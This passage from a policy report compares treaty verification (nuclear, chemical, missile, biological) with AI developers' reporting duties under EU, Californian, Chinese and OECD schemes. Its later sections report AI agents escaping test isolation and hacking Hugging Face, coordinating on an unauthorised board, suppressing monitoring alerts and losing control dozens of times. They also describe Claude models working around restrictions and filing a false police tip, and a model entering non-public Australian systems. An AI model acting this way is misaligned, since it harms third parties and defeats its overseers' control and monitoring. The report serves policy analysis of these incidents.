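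Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. At 60%, that amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities, though Iran would normally have to enrich it further for a weapon. Inspectors have not been able to verify how much survived. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in November 2026 the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. This is not a finding that Iran did so. Without access, a verifier may be unable to determine whether a state has complied.

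### Chemical weapons and civilian industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same sequence to materials with many more civilian uses. Its 193 parties had to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, verified the destruction of all 72,304 declared tonnes, which ended in July 2023 when the United States destroyed its last munitions. The declarations set the amount to destroy, and inspectors at the destruction plants confirmed that the weapons went into the furnaces or reactors.

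The Convention also covers ordinary industry, because many chemicals have both civilian and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of some inks and can be turned into mustard gas in one step. The treaty lists chemicals in three schedules according to their danger and usefulness, and companies report to their governments if they handle more than set amounts. The third schedule covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk. Governments must declare each plant that produces more than 30 tonnes of these a year, and inspectors may visit plants that produce more than 200 tonnes.

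The OPCW normally carries out about 240 industrial inspections a year among several thousand eligible plants. If there were 4,000 plants, each equally likely to be inspected, a cheating plant would have a 6% chance of inspection in any year. The OPCW improves on these odds by visiting plants with more dangerous chemicals more often. Even so, routine inspections probably do more to keep companies honest in their declarations than to catch a government determined to hide a weapons plant.

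Chemical companies accepted inspectors partly because of managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. During a challenge inspection, the strictest kind, a host may remove confidential papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may restrict chemical analysis to whether listed substances are present, so that inspectors learn nothing else about a company's recipe. It may also ask them to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing all of them.

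If the host denies inspectors full access to a place, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing there violates the treaty. It might let an inspector look through a doorway, for example, or open a covered tank enough to show what kind of equipment it is. The Additional Protocol similarly allows managed access at nuclear sites to protect commercial and security secrets, but the IAEA must still be able to do what is needed to give credible assurance that the site contains no undeclared material.

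Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory, declared or not. The inspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. On paper this is one of the strongest inspection rights in any arms-control treaty, but no state has ever used it. A government that asks for an inspection may have to reveal how it came to suspect the site, and if inspectors arrive too late and find nothing, the inspected state will seem innocent.

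Syria shows that checking the weapons a state declares can miss those it does not. It joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. OPCW experts kept finding gaps in the declaration, including traces of nerve agents at places where Syria had reported none. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW found that Syrian government aircraft used sarin again in April 2017, at Khan Shaykhun. After President Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 further sites might be connected with the programme. Verification had ensured the destruction of the declared stockpile, which was a real gain, but the OPCW had not obtained a complete declaration after a decade of questioning Syria.

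### Missiles that both sides could count

Under the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow, the two countries inspected each other, with no international inspectorate, and a joint commission discussed complaints. Harack and colleagues observe that new methods of verifying missiles late in the Cold War helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 possible. The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. A complete ban is easier to check than a limit because a single missile found after the deadline is a violation, so inspectors don't have to count the rest.

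Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bases, and notified each other of movements and planned destruction. Inspectors then checked the initial lists, watched the missiles being destroyed, and confirmed that bases had closed. By June 1991, the two sides had eliminated 2,692 missiles. The treaty also allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five.

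Some of the checking was continuous. American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk because it still made a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20. They monitored traffic leaving the plant and could examine vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet inspectors similarly monitored a factory in Utah. Satellite photographs of a container leaving Votkinsk could not have shown which missile was inside.

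Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, but its ban remained. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied that the missile could fly far enough to break the treaty, and in 2019 it displayed what it said was the missile's launch canister. Visitors could learn very little about the missile's range from a stationary canister. Other countries had to judge between Russia's denial and American intelligence, much of it secret. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

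New START, in force from February 2011, limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Because both sides could keep large arsenals, checking compliance required counting weapons. Twice a year they exchanged data on their forces. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number, and each side notified the other when it moved one between bases or converted or destroyed it. They exchanged more than 25,000 notifications in the first 12 years. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and other technical means of observation. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a similar promise could help with finding data centres under an AI agreement.

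Data exchanges gave each government a detailed account of the other's forces, which its intelligence services could compare with satellite images. But those images cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. To check that, each side could make up to 18 on-site inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts then opened it, with the warheads covered so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

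If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, and inspectors checked ten missiles a year chosen at random across the whole force, they would have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of missing every overloaded missile in the first year and a 12% chance over two years. With such a small sample, a state could hide a few extra warheads for a long time, but it would run a serious risk of detection if it cheated on a scale that changed the military balance.

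The two sides had carried out 328 inspections when the pandemic halted them in March 2020. Russia refused to let them resume in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, ending its data exchanges and most notifications. The United States then withheld its own data in response. In the last full exchange, in September 2022, Russia had declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. The US State Department later judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit during parts of 2024, but it no longer had the declarations or inspections to check. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

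### Biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but created no organisation to inspect its members. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. The weakness became apparent in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected an accident at a military laboratory and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but nobody had the right to inspect the site. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible, and by then defectors had described a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

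Since 1987, parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged annual reports called confidence-building measures. The forms cover high-containment laboratories, defensive research, vaccine factories, unusual outbreaks and past weapons programmes. Submitting them is a political commitment, and there is no penalty for failing to do so. For most of the scheme's history, fewer than half of the parties submitted reports in a given year, but recently a little over half of the nearly 190 parties have done so. The reports help governments learn what laboratories exist and whom to ask about them, but no one checks the reports' contents, and many are not public.

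During the 1990s the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations, visits to declared facilities and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the visits would expose its biodefence work and its drug companies' trade secrets without catching cheats. The negotiations collapsed, and the parties have not agreed on a replacement.

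The first half of the American argument was hard to answer. A state can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample and destroy it within hours, so inspectors can learn almost nothing about production by comparing opening and closing stocks. A fermenter used to make vaccine could also make a weapon in the same week. In this respect, an AI model, which can be copied, is more like a microbe than like plutonium. The protocol's supporters, who never expected exact accounting, argued that declarations and visits would make a large secret programme harder to explain, because such a programme needs buildings, staff and equipment.

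Because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, political disputes under it go directly to the Security Council. In 2022 Russia alleged that laboratories in Ukraine were doing military biological work with American support, and asked the Council to set up an investigation under the Convention. Ukraine and the United States denied the charge. Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The Council had no findings from independent inspectors to consult before the vote.

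## Routine reports from AI developers and governments

The routine reports AI developers file today resemble the annual forms of the Biological Weapons Convention more than the IAEA's accounts. Developers write the reports themselves, and officials rarely have an independent measurement to check them against. The main difference from the Convention's forms is that some AI reports are compulsory, and a false one can lead to a fine. Governments report almost nothing yet, because the Council of Europe's treaty is not in force. A state that wants regular information about foreign AI therefore has to start with what developers publish or tell regulators in Brussels, Sacramento and Beijing.

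How useful a routine report is to an outsider depends on what triggers it, what it must contain and who may read it. It also depends on whether the reader can ask for more information and what consequences the company would face for lying.

### The European Union

The AI Act sorts general-purpose models into two groups by the amount of compute used to train them. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission's definition covers models that can generate language and were trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. A hundred H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would reach that figure in 29 days, so many modest developers have to comply. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute reaches 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning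 that the model will reach it, but may argue that the model poses no such risk. Developers send these notifications through EU SEND, a platform the Commission uses to keep the documents confidential.

Developers in both groups must also prepare technical documentation that describes the model's architecture, training process, data sources, and the computation and energy used. They keep this documentation and hand it over only if the AI Office asks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, national authorities that need the information for their own supervision can have the AI Office request it on their behalf. The Act does not give governments outside the Union this option.

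Developers give the public a summary of the training data that follows a template. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that developers who continue to train a model after release must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a material change. Larger companies need to list only the top 10% of the internet domains they collected text from, ranked by the amount of content taken, so a summary can comply with the template and still omit the other 90%.

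If a model poses systemic risk, the developer must also assess and reduce the risks, test the model, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Most leading developers follow the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they meet these requirements. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Under the safety chapter, a company sends the AI Office its safety framework and, for each model, a report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable, but the public sees a summary at most. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must show compliance in some other way.

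The Commission can ask any of these developers for further documents and information. According to Mondaq, a developer that ignores a request or gives an inaccurate, incomplete or misleading answer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

### California and "trust but verify"

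California's law grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which based its principles on "trust but verify". Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the state trusts companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies are then supposed to check what the companies say.

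The law itself, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. The count includes later fine-tuning, and the duties begin when a developer starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have three main reporting duties:

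- They must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they define dangerous capabilities, when they use outside assessors and how they protect model weights. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons.
- By the time they release a new model, they must publish a transparency report. It summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.
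- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models.

The confidential summaries cover models that the public cannot yet use, which a foreign government would find especially hard to learn about. But the summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them.

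SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so a commitment such as "we will not release a model that scores above this limit" becomes legally enforceable. But the law doesn't specify the limit, so a company can write a vague or undemanding framework and easily comply with it.

The law relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. It gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand the full assessment behind a summary or to inspect a developer's records. Only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. The ban on false or misleading statements exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must generally describe and justify each redaction and keep the unredacted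 text for five years, which would help an investigator who later obtained it.

In early 2026, after the duties had begun, California's Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving companies an interim contact, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom moved to strengthen the checking. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked state agencies whether independent organisations should verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The resulting recommendations go further, calling for the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even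 stronger* (2026). Companies would also have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. These proposals are not yet law. New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to SB 53, so a weakness in California's design may appear in theirs too.

### China

In China, whether a company must file depends on the service it offers, not on the size of its model. Interim measures in force since August 2023 require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, if it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers almost any public chatbot, including one from a small company, but not a huge model that a laboratory trains for its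 own use.

The company tests its own service, or hires someone to do it, using an unusually exact national standard. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. It asks the model at least 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A separate list contains questions the model should refuse to answer, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. Most of the 31 risks concern unlawful, discriminatory or politically unacceptable content, so a foreign government learns little from a pass about the risks of biological weapons or loss of control.

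Chinese provincial officials review the application before the national regulator does, and they usually question the model themselves. Regulators in the EU and California do not routinely do this before a release. The Chinese regulator publishes the names of approved services, 302 of them by the end of 2024, but not their test results. Officials can also require a company to explain its algorithms and the source, size and type of its training data. A company that files false material can lose its registration, which could force it to close its service. In serious cases, it can also be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, a trivial amount for a large company.

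### The Hiroshima questionnaire and the revoked American order

The OECD's reporting framework for the Hiroshima code, which opened in February 2025, is much looser. Any organisation that develops advanced AI may answer the questionnaire, whatever the size of its models. The questions cover how the organisation identifies risks, protects its systems, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers online but does not certify that they are true, and it cannot demand more information or impose penalties.

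President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report confidentially to the Commerce Department if they were training or planning to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to describe the work, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was a thousand times lower. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule that would require quarterly reports and let officials send follow-up questions, but it had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

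The order also required anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second to report its location and total computing power. Roughly 100,000 H100 chips in one data centre would reach that speed.

| Scheme | What triggers a report | What the public sees | What officials see | Who can demand more | Penalty for a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU; extra duties from 10²⁵ FLOP | Training-data summary; sometimes a safety summary | Notifications; technical files on request; safety reports from Code signatories | European Commission | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
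| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Safety framework and transparency report | Summaries of risk from internal use | No power for the office that receives the reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| China's filing rules | Offering the public a service that could influence opinion | Name of the approved service | Security assessment and test results | Cyberspace Administration | Loss of registration; small fine |
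| OECD questionnaire | The developer's choice | All published answers | Nothing further | Nobody | None |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶ operations, or a very large cluster | Nothing | Training plans, security, test results, clusters | Commerce Department | Federal law on false statements |

### What companies have reported so far

The most detailed study of voluntary promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It covers eight commitments that 16 companies made in 2023 and 2024, and divides them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company received a point for each indicator that its publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about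 three-quarters, and much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, got four, or 13%. The companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, on which 11 of them scored zero. The paper's abstract gives the average for this commitment as 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. The individual scores match the lower figure, since three companies earned two of the three available points and two earned one, for a total of eight points out of 48.

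These scores measure published evidence, and Wang and colleagues stress that a company may have kept a promise without saying so. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Some high scores are misleading. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and sound, partly because those without models that generate either received full credit. A foreign government could use the study to decide which companies to question, but not to conclude that Apple broke its commitments more often than OpenAI.

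Only twenty organisations took part in the first round of the OECD scheme in 2025. They included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and several large Japanese companies, but none of the leading Chinese developers. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, found in 2025 that only a small minority of China's leading developers published the results of safety tests. Developers with public chatbots would have had to file test results with the regulator, so they had probably done more testing than they published.

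Compulsory reporting in Europe also had a poor start. The duty to publish training-data summaries began in August 2025. Seven months later, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, assessed five published summaries, many of them from open-source developers. They judged four adequate, but not Microsoft's summary for its Phi model. They found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. They argued that well-funded companies could write acceptable summaries, since small teams had done so.

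Not every missing summary was a violation. Models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish one, as PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Mandatory Template for Disclosing AI Training Data* (2025) notes. Later models get no extension, but until August 2026 the Commission could not fine a company that ignored the duty.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining the power to do so. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, dates them to 24 August 2026. Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

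Some of the requests asked about safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to companies that had published no training-data summary and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Mondaq counts more than 30 companies in this second group alone, but the Commission spokesman quoted in Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) seems to have meant more than 30 across both groups. Recipients included companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, and Arab48 reports that some were Chinese. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. The requests oblige companies that had published nothing to account for their practices, including companies whose home governments could not or would not ask, but a request is not a finding that the company broke the law.

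### What a self-report can establish

A report written by the inspected party is weak evidence that its contents are true, but it records what that party claimed and when, so later evidence can show the claim to be false. California's lawsuit against OpenAI illustrates this. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In November, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company and called its promises about safety and security deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He could make that accusation only because OpenAI had made such promises. Bonta brought the claims under the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for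 a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

Much of the evidence in California's complaint against OpenAI came from the company itself. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had also disclosed that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A company that had disclosed less would have been harder to sue. If regulators punish candid companies more often than secretive ones, companies will probably disclose less in future reports.

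Later evidence can contradict only a specific claim, and SB 53 leaves companies largely free to stay vague. Omissions are even harder to deal with. Suppose a company uses the Chinese standard to test a chatbot that gives acceptable answers 88% of the time. With 1,000 random questions, the chatbot has only about a 3% chance of reaching the 90% pass mark by luck. If the company repeats the test 20 times with fresh questions and files only the best result, it has a more than 40% chance of passing. The filed score would be accurate, but an official who didn't know about the other 19 tests would draw the wrong conclusion.

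Regulators can reduce this problem by asking questions that require complete answers. If an official asks for the results of every test on a model, and for a statement that there were no others, a developer that leaves out the 19 failures is lying. The European rules suit this approach because the Commission can fine a company for an incomplete answer. California's reports are mostly summaries, which have to leave things out, and the state would need to show that an omission made the summary materially misleading.

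Employees are the most likely source of information about what a report omits. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general. According to CalMatters, the governor's experts want to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. In Europe, companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office if they think its developer has broken the rules.

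Officials can also compare reports, much as the IAEA compares one state's exports with another's imports. If a developer told the OECD that outside experts test all its major models, but its Californian transparency report for one of them mentioned no outside experts, any reader could spot the contradiction. The method is weaker for AI because both documents come from the same company, which can repeat a false statement, whereas the buyer and seller in nuclear trade report separately. Foreign governments can compare only the published documents. SB 53 lets California pass incident and whistleblower reports to the federal government and state agencies but makes no provision for sending them abroad.

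Officials could have used the hardware reports under the 2023 US executive order to check companies' accounts of their training. A cluster that can perform 10²⁰ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed all year, completes about 1.26 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for twelve training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. If its owner had reported only two such runs, an official could have asked what the chips were doing for the rest of the year. The owner might well have answered that they were serving customers, and electricity bills or customer records could have supported that answer. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires developers to list all their clusters.

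## Incident reports and alerts between states

An incident report is a notice to an authority or another state that an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. Officials can notice when a routine report is missing because it is due on a schedule, but incident reports have no schedule, so the regulator's files won't show that a developer failed to send one.

Before a foreign government hears of an incident, the developer must detect it, classify it as serious enough to report, and notify an authority at home. That authority must then investigate and share what it learns, though in an emergency it might warn other states before investigating. If all five steps must succeed, and each works 90% of the time independently of the others, the foreign government will learn of 0.9⁵, or 59%, of serious incidents. If each step works 70% of the time, it will learn of 17%.

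### What California and the European Union require

Under SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, a developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
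- A model deceives its developer in order to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only the provision on deception clearly applies before anyone is harmed.

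The EU's AI Act also defines a serious incident mainly by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report such incidents without undue delay. The voluntary Code of Practice allows two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025) sets out what the reports must contain.

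| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| First report | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; the 24-hour notice may go to another suitable authority, such as the police | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
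| Contents | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | Timeline, harm, people affected, chain of events, the model's role, root cause and corrective action |
| Later reports | Optional | Every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days |

A one-paragraph report could satisfy the Californian law. Another government would learn much more from the European report, because an account of the cause can show whether that government's own developers have the same weakness.

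Both sets of deadlines start only when the developer becomes aware of the incident. A company that doesn't look closely can therefore report an incident months after it happens and still be on time. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to watch news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a way to report problems. California now has a portal where members of the public, as well as developers, can report incidents confidentially (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*).

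Fear of penalties could also discourage reporting, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI may have increased that fear. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, notes that the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but questions whether this will hold in practice.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved about 700 OpenAI agents, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. OpenAI was evaluating the agents' cybersecurity skills. It disclosed the break-in publicly that month, and METR, an independent evaluator, published an investigation in August. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI also filed a report in California, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will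 publish anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2027.

It is doubtful that SB 53 required a report. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the dangers the law describes, but nobody has reported deaths or injuries from this one, or damage anywhere near $1 billion. The provision on deception comes closer to requiring one. Its exception for tests may not apply, because OpenAI was testing whether the agents could hack, not whether they would deceive it. METR found that agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and California could call this deception that defeated OpenAI's controls. OpenAI could answer that the agents broke rules without deceiving anyone, or that the episode did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

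In Europe, the break-in would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach, with a report due within five days. But the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The exemption could matter if any of the agents ran on an unreleased model. Lawmakers do not seem to have anticipated a test that was meant to be isolated but accidentally reached a real company.

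OpenAI's public disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found that three of its models had compromised real systems belonging to three organisations. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. According to Anthropic, the earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for about three months. Incidents this rare, about one in 47,000 runs, are easy to miss unless a company is searching for them. If OpenAI had only sent a confidential report to officials in Sacramento, Anthropic might not have searched.

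### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by its Claude models on real websites, including some that belonged to government agencies. In most cases, Claude could not complete a task and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes one case in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

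The best-documented case began on 18 July, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in a form there, falsely claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched a description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms (The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*). The tip went to spam and never reached investigators.

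Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered its model's false tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and met them the next day. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to notify the police, 81 days in total. A 24-hour reporting deadline would have shortened the delay by about eight days, while a weekly check of the model's submissions could have shortened it by more than two months.

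Neither California nor the EU appears to have required a report. The tip injured nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure, and there is no sign that Claude deceived Anthropic. Anderson reports that the company still notified each American agency involved and briefed the White House. The Philadelphia police already had the tip in their records, but they learned that an AI model had written it only when Anthropic told them. A less forthcoming company could have said nothing, with little risk of being found out.

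An incident of this kind has already affected a foreign government. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian service for Medicare statistics during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had accessed records about individual patients. Even if SB 53 had covered this incident, it would have required a report to California, not to Australia.

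### Proposals to widen the definitions

In August, OpenAI called for California to amend SB 53 so that developers would monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Such monitoring would address detection, which caused most of the delay in Anthropic's cases. The proposed wording would probably cover the break-in at Hugging Face, but not the false tip, because anyone could use the police form.

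Governor Newsom's September order also asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations that followed on 18 November support wider reporting. They would also have companies develop verified shutdown protocols for their models and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, Random Lengths News reports.

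A lower threshold could bring in many more reports, as OpenAI's at least 80 losses of control during testing suggest. If each case required a full investigation, officials could easily overlook the important ones. California might do better to ask for prompt, detailed reports of serious cases and brief, regular lists of minor ones, so that officials could still see a pattern.

### An alert line between Washington and Beijing

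On 20 September, after meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Straits Times reported that Bessent gave no details of how it would work. A day later, he called it an "incident line" and said the two sides should next discuss which dangers mattered most, such as uncontrollable agents or attacks by non-state groups (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*). Trump and Xi endorsed a channel at their summit later that week.

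The two governments have made little visible progress since then. In mid-November it was still unclear which incidents would qualify, and EconoTimes could find no public statement of who would staff the channel or what a government should do after receiving an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China promised greater cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

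An alert could be valuable even between governments that distrust each other. If AI agents from an American laboratory disrupted a Chinese hospital's network, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told The Straits Times that agreed contacts, incident categories and emergency procedures could help establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. But a hotline is useful only if someone answers it, and in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade.

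Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, considers a more encouraging precedent, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. The centers work around the clock and carried the thousands of routine notifications under New START. The treaty listed the events that required a message, so duty officers did not have to decide each time whether to tell the other side about a missile. The AI channel has no such list, so each alert would require a political decision to admit that something had gone wrong.

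Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society and the AI policy researcher Simon Hedlin raise a more basic objection in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. They argue that AI companies in the two countries do not currently give their own governments the information the channel would need.

No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and bills that would require this had stalled in Congress when Lee and Hedlin wrote in October. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September, commits them to find and fix security problems but sets no deadline for reporting them to a regulator. The main federal testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, so it could struggle to investigate reported incidents.

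China's government has much more power over its companies, but it divides responsibility for AI among several agencies. Lee and Hedlin observe that some of these agencies lack technical skill, while many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or internal records. China's general cybersecurity rules give many network operators only hours to report a serious incident. They mainly cover harm to the operator's own network, so they might not apply to a laboratory whose AI agents damaged someone else's.

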